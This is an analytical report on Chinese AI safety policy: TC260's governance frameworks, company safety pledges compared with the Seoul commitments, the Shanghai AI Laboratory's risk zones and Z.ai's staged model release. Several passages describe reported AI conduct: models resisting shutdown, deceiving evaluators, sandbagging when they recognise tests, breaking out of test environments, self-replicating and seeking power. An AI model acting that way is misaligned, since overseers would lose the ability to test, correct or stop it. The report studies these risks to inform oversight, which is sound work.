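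The 2025 edition also grades risks on five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people use it. TC260 expects each industry's regulators to adapt the scale to their field.

Two expert commentaries treated the edition as a turning point. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on CAC's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap". He described the bottom line as national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. CAC thus chose a colleague of IDAIS signatories to explain the text to the public, but the commentary does not show that he or they drafted any of it.

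Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes. He said it had brought existential risks "into policy considerations", in Sheehan and Singer's translation. He saw the new principle as a guard against runaway AI that could threaten human survival.

Both men were writing to explain and promote the document, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. Sheehan and Singer are more careful: they note that the 2025 edition covers nearly thirty risks, and they expect control of political content to remain a main focus.

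### The 2026 edition

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer describes loss of control only as a future possibility. Its preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. The framework says people should watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

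That last point closely resembles the warning that Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI, gave at WAIC in July 2025. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because this is a common way to express the worry, but Zheng is at least as likely a source as the scientists in the dialogues.

New material in the framework covers models that mislead the people testing them. TC260 lists this under inherent risks, beside hallucinations and vulnerability to malicious instructions. It warns that a model pursuing a task may break rules, gain access or resources without permission, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed note reports cases in which models resisted being shut down, did worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concluded that such behaviour makes systems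 harder to control and interrupt, and the results of safety tests harder to trust.

The note cites industry reports. The break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier closely matches the last case. The Framework now describes the problem as present, as the Shanghai signatories did, but by September 2026 anyone who followed the news could have written the same passage.

TC260 also criticized the safety mechanisms of both closed and open models. The company alone designs a closed model's safeguards, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Other people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. This criticism is more candid than the 2025 text, and it repeats a point about open weights that the London signatories made five months earlier.

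The framework describes two cyberattack dangers. The first, which most worried the London signatories, is that attackers with little skill can now carry out complex operations by giving orders in plain language. The second is that an agent with a legitimate task might overstep its rules, form the intention to attack without being ordered to, and break into other systems, in serious cases causing large-scale incidents without warning.

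A separate annex covers agents. According to OhmyNews, it asks organisations to give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, to have a person approve high-risk operations, and to withdraw an agent's credentials and clear up its leftover processes when they retire it. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. Clearing up leftover processes is a modest version of the Oxford idea that shutting down a system should include everything it has left running. Wen says the new emphasis on agents is there because what they do online now has effects in the physical world.

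The 2026 edition also contains the Framework's most direct reference to catastrophe. TC260 included a commitment to "actively study consensus norms for responding to catastrophic AI risks" (in translation) among its general principles. This partly accepts the Venice signatories' call for consensus on risks and red lines. TC260 did not say who would agree on the norms, and the commitment to study them does not oblige anyone to adopt them.

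### Beside the Beijing red lines

The table compares the Framework with the five red lines that scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024. It splits the line on replication and improvement in two because TC260 took up each part at a different time. "Exact" means that the drafters named the same ability or behaviour, even if in different words. "Partial" means that they named only some of it.

| Beijing red line | 2024 edition | Match | Closest later wording | Match |
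|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | AI "conducting self-replication" | Exact | 2025: AI "self-replicating" | Exact |
| Improving itself | None | Missing | 2025: sudden "leaps" in intelligence | Partial |
| | | | 2026: models recursively improve themselves | Exact |
| Power seeking | "seeking for external power, and attempting to seize control from humans" | Exact | 2025: AI seeks external power and competes with humanity for control | Exact |
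| Assisting weapon development | AI makes weapons of mass destruction much easier for non-experts | Partial | 2025: extremists or terrorists could design, make and use them | Partial |
| Cyberattacks | People use AI to launch automatic attacks | Partial | 2026: agents decide to attack and do so on their own | Exact |
| Deception | None | Missing | 2026: models deceive evaluators and hide their abilities | Exact |

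By 2026 TC260 had named the substance of every red line except the one on weapons. TC260 was concerned with amateurs and terrorists, while the scientists' red line covers help to anyone, including a state's own weapons laboratories, which a government committee has an obvious reason to leave out.

The 2024 framework looks more like a summary of ideas then circulating among AI researchers than a copy of the Beijing statement, though the statement may have contributed to those ideas. The framework came only six months after the Beijing meeting and, like the scientists' red lines, lists replication and power seeking. But it also lists self-awareness, which the red lines do not mention, and leaves out deception, which has its own red line. Someone copying from the statement would probably not have made both changes.

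The framework also matches the scientists' statements much more closely in subject than in obligation. The scientists' red lines are prohibitions. TC260 wrote that AI might copy itself and is improving itself, but prohibited neither. The 2026 preface describes recursive improvement as a trend that calls for vigilance, whereas the Beijing signatories considered it a red line if it happened without human help.

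### Words from the leadership

Other phrases in the 2026 edition clearly come from China's leaders. The table shows translations of some of its principles beside the leaders' earlier statements.

| What the leaders said | What TC260 wrote in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Xi, April 2025 and July 2026: systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Build systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" |
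| Xi, July 2026: laws and other measures to prevent malicious use | Build a system of laws and regulations, and "prevent abuse and malicious use" |
| Xi, July 2026: keep AI "always under human control" | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
| Li Qiang, July 2025: a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible" | Form "at an early date" a global governance framework with broad consensus |

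The first three come from a single paragraph, the principle on preventing loss of control, which reads almost like a paraphrase of Xi's speech two months earlier and lists monitoring, warning and emergency response in the same order. CAC drafters would have been careful to include the leader's latest words, so where the Framework parallels the Venice request on AI incidents, its wording comes from Xi.

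The idea of preventing loss of control seems to have moved the other way, from the technical drafters to Xi.

The 2026 version of the principle also focuses on a narrower danger, opening with the "prominent" risk that agents' behaviour will get out of control. This focus suits the ministries, which had issued their agent guidelines in May. However, TC260 still lists escape from human control among the derivative risks.

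### Ideology, chips and sovereignty

Much of the Framework has no counterpart in the scientists' statements. From the start, TC260 counted AI-generated content that threatens "ideological security" as a safety risk. It also warned of "cognitive warfare", in which foreign actors spread fake news or use social media bots to set the agenda and interfere in a country's internal affairs. To counter this, TC260 wanted better technology for detecting AI-generated content, which could help domestic censors as well as expose foreign propaganda.

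The framework also lists American export controls, though it does not name the United States. The 2024 edition says that certain countries may use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the AI supply chain, cutting off chips, software and tools. The 2026 edition adds services, which presumably means access to foreign models or cloud computing. The 2024 edition nonetheless tells Chinese developers to obey export control requirements when they provide models abroad.

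This broad idea of safety leads the Framework both to encourage open-source AI and to warn about its risks. To protect the supply chain, the drafters of the 2024 edition recommended releasing AI technology on open-source terms and jointly developing chips and software. A year later, they warned that open models help criminals. Both positions are sensible, but a ministry that wants to promote open models can cite the Framework as easily as one that wants to restrict them. Wen says the 2026 edition calls for stronger safety management of the open-source ecosystem, which may be an attempt at compromise.

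OhmyNews lists further concerns in the 2026 edition, including cultural diversity, unequal access to AI, limits on carbon emissions, and algorithms that feed people only what they already like. The edition's appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. OhmyNews concludes that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of the state and society.

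That contrast is oversimplified, since OhmyNews itself says the 2026 edition includes every catastrophic risk in the American debate. Brian Tse of Concordia AI gives a better account in Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters. He says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The Framework lists many risks without ranking them, so its drafters could add deceptive models in 2026 without removing any of the risks that concern censors.

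### Thresholds, stopping and outside checks

The scientists wanted certain abilities to trigger certain duties, but the Framework's grades carry no comparable duties. The 2025 scheme grades a system on three factors, of which one is its intelligence and the other two concern its use. According to SESEC, the standard that TC260 is preparing from the scheme is about grading AI applications. A mediocre chatbot used in every hospital could therefore receive a higher grade than a far more capable unreleased model. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic".

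Registration under the 2024 proposal would at least have depended on the system itself. But the threshold had no number, so it could not oblige anyone to act, and even a number would have led only to registration and general safety measures, not to the safety case that the Venice signatories wanted. A threshold would be most useful for models that deceive their evaluators, but TC260's 2026 passage on them describes the behaviour without setting a level at which a developer would have to act.

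The framework also doesn't tell developers when to halt. Under the 2024 edition, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a commercial product, providers should reserve the right to end a service when customers abuse it, and users in sensitive sectors should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods. The circuit breakers of 2025 and the agent controls of 2026 extend this approach. All these measures apply to systems already in use, whereas the scientists wanted proof of safety before release. In 2024 TC260 asked developers only to judge for themselves whether a product was ready for the legal and risk requirements of its market.

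The 2026 edition may even lean the other way. Its first principle promotes regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new technology under supervision and have room to make and correct mistakes. OhmyNews reports that the arrangements include entry conditions for each field and conditions for exemption from liability. A sandbox can be a sound way to learn about a new product, but it assumes that mistakes will be small enough to correct, and the Beijing signatories did not accept that assumption for the abilities on their list. However, the same principle promises timely measures against risks to "human survival and development", a phrase missing from the corresponding 2024 passage.

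The Framework has moved closer to the scientists' position on outside checks. In 2024 TC260 asked developers to test their models regularly, write detailed reports and propose improvements, but did not ask them to share the reports. It asked only providers to report to the authorities, and only about incidents and vulnerabilities. The 2025 version called for an AI safety assessment system. After the 2026 release, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators (quoted in CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

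Li's institute helped to draft the edition, so the Framework does not leave everything to the companies. If regulators made his system compulsory and used it to test frontier models for the abilities in the Beijing red lines, China would be much closer to the audits that the Oxford signatories wanted. But Li did not list such abilities, and his system would operate inside China, so it would not give other governments the means to check Chinese claims that the scientists asked for in Venice and Shanghai. For international cooperation, the 2026 edition refers to WAICO, whose announced work includes no such checks.

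Testing is also weaker in practice than Li described. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind the United States'. In 2026 Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre that helped with the drafting, told state media that compliance testing still needed work. He said China lacked, and urgently needed, regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components, and for whether a model's safety guardrails hold.

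## What Chinese developers have pledged

Chinese developers were signing safety pledges while TC260 was writing its voluntary guidance. Three have joined the Seoul commitments, in which companies from several countries agreed to say in advance how much risk would be too much. A much larger group has signed a domestic pledge that CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, wrote in December 2024. The domestic pledge resembles the Seoul commitments in places, but its signatories do not promise to hold back a dangerous model.

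### Three Chinese names on the Seoul list

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the opening of an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, and Zhipu AI was the only Chinese one. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the scientists' statement on red lines in Beijing two months earlier. His signature may do little to explain why Zhipu joined, since ByteDance's head of research also signed in Beijing and ByteDance did not join the commitments.

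Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the people who drew up the commitments approached other Chinese companies before the summit and gave them the chance to join. He therefore doubts that these companies stayed away for lack of interest, but he doesn't report what reasons they gave.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began, the UK government added more organisations to its list, including two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). MiniMax is a start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, had heard the scientists present their red lines in Beijing. By September 2025 the list had 20 companies, three of them Chinese.

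The signatories' main promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the time of the Paris summit. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what each company has to work out and make public:

- the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, with reasons and examples
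- the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds, including protection for the weights of unreleased models
- the steps the company will take if a model reaches a threshold

The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot reduce the risk enough. Of the commitments Chinese developers have signed as companies, this is the closest to the Beijing red lines. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", whereas the scientists wanted the same red lines for everyone and proof that would satisfy a regulator.

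The commitments also cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a Chinese developer a few months behind the leading American companies could argue that none of its models qualify. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only days before the deadline for publishing a framework.

### The December 2024 pledge

The AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT manages, published its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024 with 17 signatories. The English copy (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024) lists them by legal name, which makes some of the best-known companies hard to identify. Beijing Volcano Engine belongs to ByteDance, Shanghai Xiyu is MiniMax, and "DeepQuest" is a mistranslation of DeepSeek. The other signatories are Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm,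 360, Zhipu, 01.AI, China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list also signed at home, and the other 14 of the 17 domestic signatories have signed only at home. Some developers, including Moonshot AI, Stepfun and RealAI, are on neither list. Singer names Moonshot, along with DeepSeek, as the maker of a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. Although Stepfun and RealAI are not signatories, a co-founder of Stepfun and the chief executive of RealAI have each signed an IDAIS statement.

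In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. Put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, set "realistic" risk baselines, manage risks from development through to use, and take appropriate precautions with open-source releases.
2. Have experts attack their models before each release or update, which is known as red-teaming. For large models, the tests should concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on fields such as education, health care, finance and law.
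3. Protect training data from deliberate contamination, and encrypt and restrict access to business and user data.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that their systems run on, try regularly to break into them, and prepare for emergencies.
5. Disclose their safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it is suitable, what its limits are and what risks it carries.
6. Research the safety of new applications such as AI agents and robots, publish the findings, and build AI that helps with society's most pressing problems.

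Only the sixth promise mentions loss of control, and only briefly. In it, the companies pledge to look for "biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, but they don't say what they would do if they found any.

Much of the rest is ordinary corporate security, and the third and fourth promises could apply equally to a company without a language model, such as a bank. Such general promises suit a varied group of signatories, which includes DeepSeek, a telephone company and Megvii, which is known for facial recognition. This variety may also be one reason why the text has no thresholds for extreme risk, since many of the signatories would have had nothing to measure against them.

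The pledge carries more official weight than a similar one from an American trade association would, because MIIT backs both CAICT and the AIIA. Singer argues that such pledges can also foreshadow regulation. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations through the AIIA and wrote a joint pledge on industry self-discipline, and he credits the recommendations with helping prepare the way for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, a later rule could make safety teams and pre-release testing compulsory, but this pledge contains no threshold or duty to stop for a rule to adopt.

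### What changed in July 2025

Yu Xiaohui of CAICT presented the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework at CnAISDA's plenary in July 2025. IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID released it with him. The Chinese title uses the same word for safety as in 2024, *anquan*, but the translators now render it as "security and safety".

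Concordia AI compared the versions and found that the first five promises had not changed. The drafters rewrote the sixth, in which companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse "in high-risk scenarios". They also added a seventh, in which companies promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety, share experience of identifying and reducing risks, and improve the public's AI skills.

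Concordia sees slightly more emphasis on frontier safety in this, and notes that the drafters did not define the risks. Yu named some of them when he warned about weapons at the same session, so the drafters presumably left them out on purpose.

The rewriting also removed the sentence about agents and robots, including its mention of "uncontrollable elements". The new wording in the sixth promise is about people misusing AI, in both Chinese (滥用, "abuse") and English. The drafters may have thought that preventing "risks in frontier fields" would cover a system that escapes control, but a company reading the 2025 text would not learn that it should look for one. The timing is odd, because two CAICT experts had just signed the IDAIS statement on deceptive AI.

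It is less clear who has committed to the new version. In the 2024 text, the companies make the commitments in their own name. At the start of the 2025 text, the members of CnAISDA, which are universities and research institutes, launch the commitments under CAICT's leadership. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round". A reader replied beneath the article that there had been no second round. According to the reader, the new text was the AIIA's plan for future work, which companies had not yet been asked to sign, and DeepSeek had reported that same month on how it was carrying out the first pledge.

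Concordia lists five new signatories among the changes made in July 2025 (the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE), but these companies seem to have signed the 2024 commitments rather than the 2025 text. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, published in January 2026, counts 22 signatories for the 2024 commitments, which is the original 17 plus these five, and gives no number for the 2025 text. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that the company had lost interest in safety. Nor do these sources show that 22 Chinese companies have signed the 2025 promises on frontier misuse and global dialogue. The 2025 text is also hard to describe as a work plan, because it has the same form as the first pledge and mostly the same sentences.

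The older number is also still used abroad. China Daily reported in February 2026 that the new International AI Safety Report mentions voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. None of the five newcomers is best known for building large models, so the longer list does little to make up for the absence of Moonshot and Stepfun.

CAICT said in July 2025 that it would work with the signatories to put the new text into practice through disclosure and testing. Disclosure had already begun, with 18 companies submitting descriptions of their practices that month. But in its January 2026 report, CAICT still described testing as something the industry could do in future, perhaps through regulatory sandboxes or with third parties. It wrote that one benefit of testing would be to make sure companies' disclosures are true. It cited a pilot in Singapore in which companies had their systems tested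 under a common scheme and the organisers published the results.

### The Chinese and Seoul texts compared

The table sets the promises side by side. The Chinese column applies to both versions, since the 2025 changes do not affect these points.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | The company defines intolerable risk, explains its choice and monitors how close its models come | The company sets "realistic" risk baselines; nothing counts as intolerable |
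| Conditions for not deploying | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | None |
| Red-teaming | By insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts, before every release or update, with a focus on reasoning and on use in particular industries |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025, and each model's capabilities and limits | Safety measures, and each model's capabilities, limits and risks; no deadline and no required document |
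| Outside checks | The company explains how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure |
| Sanctions | None | None |

The most important difference is between a baseline and a threshold. The baselines in the Chinese version are ones that "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求), and the company is the one that knows its needs. Security engineers normally use "baseline" to mean a minimum level of protection, which a company can meet in full while building a model too dangerous to release.

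CAICT's 2026 report advises developers to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept. Its example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI deploys only models that it rates at medium risk or lower. For "red lines and bottom lines", however, the report's example is Alibaba's compliance checks on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. These are legal limits on a product, unlike the scientists' red lines. The report also describes the Seoul commitments only as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and leaves out that the signatories agreed to stop in some circumstances.

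Singer thinks the drafters left out red lines because the government, still worried about the effects of its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies, wanted to show that it was embracing AI. This is plausible, and it would explain why CAICT can recommend thresholds in a report but not put them in a pledge. Singer is less convincing when he writes that both sets of signatories promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. The Chinese companies promise to red-team their models, but the priorities they name are reliability and performance in business settings. A team could do this without testing whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

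The Chinese text is stronger in some places. It isn't limited to frontier models, so it also covers signatories whose models are slightly behind. The companies promise to red-team before updates as well as releases, and to take precautions when they publish open-source models. The Seoul signatories did not address open-source release, which matters a great deal in China. The English version refers to precautions for "open-source initiatives", while the Chinese refers more directly to the moment of release (开源时). The Seoul signatories, however, promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, which China has since made compulsory through its labelling standard.

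Outsiders could check some of this without the companies' help. Under the Seoul commitments, they can easily see whether a company has published a framework and whether it has included and explained thresholds. The signatories also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Under the Chinese pledge, anyone can see whether a company has described a model's limits and risks, disclosed its safety measures or published safety research. But the pledge sets no minimum content, so a paragraph in the terms of service might be enough.

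The promises about conduct inside the company are much harder to test. Outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese developer red-teamed a model before an update unless it publishes the results, and the words "realistic" and "appropriate" are too vague for an auditor to apply. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since researchers can download them and see how easily the safeguards can be removed, but they would still have to decide which precautions were "appropriate". The most demanding Seoul promise is also hard to test, because if a company keeps developing a model beyond its own threshold without releasing it, only its staff will know. Companies can also withhold commercially sensitive details from the public, although they should still share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

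Neither group of companies promised to spend a particular share of its research budget on safety, though the scientists had asked for a third.

### Where the Chinese wording came from

Singer believes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge, because the promises are similar and some of the language is identical. He also thinks China tends to introduce an international idea through a domestic project before joining the international version. His example is Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which came out shortly before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. He hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. Two of the 16 that had not yet signed did so within ten days of his article.

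The wording supports him, though not for the whole Seoul text. The clearest parallels are with its opening, where the signatories affirm a list of existing good practices. They promise to report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the Chinese companies promise clear information about a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups end a list by promising to use AI on the world's or society's greatest challenges. The numbered Seoul commitments on thresholds and stopping, which were new, have no such parallels in the Chinese text. If CAICT worked from the Seoul commitments, it kept the practices that companies already accepted.

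The link to the scientists is weaker. CAICT says it researched and drafted the 2024 text through the AIIA. No one from CAICT had signed an IDAIS statement by then. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT signed one the following July. Two of the companies that signed the pledge, Zhipu and ByteDance, employed people who had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, and any member of the alliance might have commented on a draft. But nothing public shows that those people commented, and the text contains none of the five red lines.

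More of the scientists' colleagues backed the 2025 version, since Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both employ several IDAIS signatories. IT Home reports that representatives of these institutions released the text, but does not name them or say that they drafted it. The Shanghai laboratory published its own risk framework that same week, with red lines for AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves. The companies' pledge does not include those red lines, whether or not the laboratory's researchers helped write it.

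CAICT's 2026 report treats the scientists' statements and the company pledges separately. It mentions the Venice and Shanghai statements under international cooperation, as examples of unofficial dialogue among scientists, and notes that the Shanghai signatories called for red lines on AI behaviour. It discusses the company pledges several pages later, under industry practice, alongside one foreign document, the Seoul commitments.

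## What Chinese developers have done since

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and called compliance in the rest of the world "patchy" as well. Frameworks were becoming common elsewhere, and at least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year before, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

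In June 2026, Zhipu AI (which now trades as Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published framework, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade AI companies. Z.ai put its name to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline. It is written for developers of open-weight models in general, and three of its eight contributors work at Z.ai and the other five at Concordia AI.

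The table covers five of the main signatories. The Index does not grade MiniMax or Tencent, so some of their entries are unclear. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, signed neither pledge.

| Company | Pledges signed | Safety framework | Published tests for frontier risks | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Seoul and domestic | None by June 2026; joint framework for open-weight models in November 2026 | Graded F in June 2026; two cyberattack benchmarks in August 2026 | Selected security partners, August 2026 |
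| MiniMax | Seoul and domestic | None by October 2025 | Unclear | Concordia AI's risk monitoring |
| DeepSeek | Domestic | None by June 2026 | Graded F in June 2026 | Peer review of its R1 model in *Nature*, September 2025; Concordia AI's risk monitoring |
| Alibaba | Domestic | None by June 2026 | Graded F in June 2026, despite some disclosure of misaligned behaviour | Concordia AI's risk monitoring |
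| Tencent | Domestic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### How the Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member that signed neither pledge, has produced the fullest Chinese framework. It published the first version of its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, and a second version a year later. The first version covered seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion.

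The laboratory and Concordia use red lines to mark outcomes they consider unacceptable, and yellow lines to give early warning that a model may be heading towards one. A developer tests its model against these lines before release and continues to monitor it afterwards.

A model that shows none of the warning signs is in the green zone, and the developer can deploy it with standard precautions. If a model crosses a yellow line, the developer needs stronger safeguards and special authorisation to deploy it. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, where the developer restricts deployment or even stops development. The developer can then reduce the risk and test again.

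This is much closer to what the scientists asked for in Venice than TC260's five risk grades are, because a model's zone depends mainly on what it can do, and each zone comes with duties. But the developer decides which zone its model is in, and no regulator has to agree.

The laboratory tried the scheme on 18 leading Chinese and foreign models and published the results as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None of the models crossed a red line. Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests. The laboratory ran some of its evaluations on Inspect, software that Britain's AI Security Institute developed, so foreign researchers can follow the method. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in its methods and the risks it studied. Elmgren and colleagues agreed, but still judged Chinese work on evaluations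 far less mature.

In February 2026 the laboratory updated five of the risk areas in version 1.5 of the report (2026). It added 17 difficult scenarios to its test of autonomous cyberattacks, and a method that sets attackers against defenders to patch vulnerabilities automatically. Harder scenarios matter because models had improved so quickly that a good result on the 2025 tests would be weak evidence that a 2026 model was safe.

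Z.ai is the only Chinese developer known to have built on the framework. The November 2026 document adopts the red and yellow lines from the second version of the laboratory's framework. On a web page about the 2025 test report (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), Tsinghua University claims that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the work, but it does not name any institutions or companies.

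### The model that Z.ai held back

Z.ai had already delayed a release before it published any framework. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, a model trained to find software vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. According to the company's own scores, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 reached 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, it came behind only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

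Z.ai first gave access to GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. It published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with them, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously said publicly that it was delaying open weights for safety reasons. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, which quotes him, also reports that Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

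The London signatories had asked developers to give trusted defenders early access, and Z.ai gave them two weeks. Maintainers of open-source software would struggle to repair thousands of flaws in that time. Z.ai then released the model under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to modify it and use it for almost anything. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models that are best at hacking.

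It is also unclear what would have made Z.ai withhold the weights. The two benchmark scores show how capable the model was, but outsiders would have needed a threshold to know in advance which score was too high for release.

Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice in the November framework, which is to be expected given who wrote it. Their main contribution is working out what happens to the Shanghai laboratory's zones when a developer gives up control of a model. In the yellow zone, the laboratory relies on checking users' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. These measures stop working once people can run the model on their own computers.

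So Tse and colleagues change what each zone allows:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, but only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone had maliciously retrained the model.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers first or by offering the model only through its own servers while it decides.
- **Red:** the developer suspends or postpones the release. If it discovers the problem after publishing the weights, it cannot recall them, and others have to limit the damage.

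To decide whether a model belongs in the green zone, a developer has to judge it by the worst that a well-funded attacker could get out of it, so a model that behaves well in ordinary tests could still fail to qualify.

Tse and colleagues also want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They weigh three sources of exposure (where people will run the model, who might abuse it, and what it can do) against society's ability to withstand the harm, and the threshold is crossed when exposure exceeds that ability. They prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each factor, which gives a developer that wants to publish plenty of room to argue that society can cope. They add that a model acceptable in a resilient society might be unacceptable in a less resilient one. This is hard to apply to open weights, because a model published in one country is available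 in all of them.

The authors recommend matching the safety effort to how a model compares with the best closed models. For a release that exceeds them, they recommend the most intensive evaluation, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring. By Z.ai's own CyberGym score, GLM-5.3 exceeded the best closed models in one respect, though its ExploitBench results suggest that it only came close. Either way, Z.ai chose its few security partners itself, which does not amount to an independent audit.

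The document's biggest gap compared with the scientists' statements is loss of control. Tse and colleagues adopt the laboratory's red lines on it but leave it out of their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence so far. But the scientists asked for a way to shut down every copy of a dangerous system, which open release makes impossible, and a model whose weights are already public would not need to steal them to spread.

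The paper does treat deception as a serious concern elsewhere. It recommends that developers disclose whether a model reasons at length before answering, and whether anyone monitors that reasoning or only the final output, since a model could form a harmful plan while its answers look harmless.

The document advises developers and does not bind Z.ai. The Seoul signatories promised to withhold models of their own, but Z.ai makes no such promise in this document.

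### Grades and measurements from outside

The Future of Life Institute's Index ranks the Chinese companies near the bottom, along with at least one company from elsewhere. Its researchers gathered public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the Institute averaged their grades into a score out of 4.3.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Best of the nine companies |
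|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had each fallen from a D in the winter 2025 edition, while Alibaba's grade had not changed. The American developer xAI and the French developer Mistral also failed overall, with lower scores than Z.ai and Alibaba. The reviewers criticised the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening or dropping promises to pause on their own if they approached a red line.

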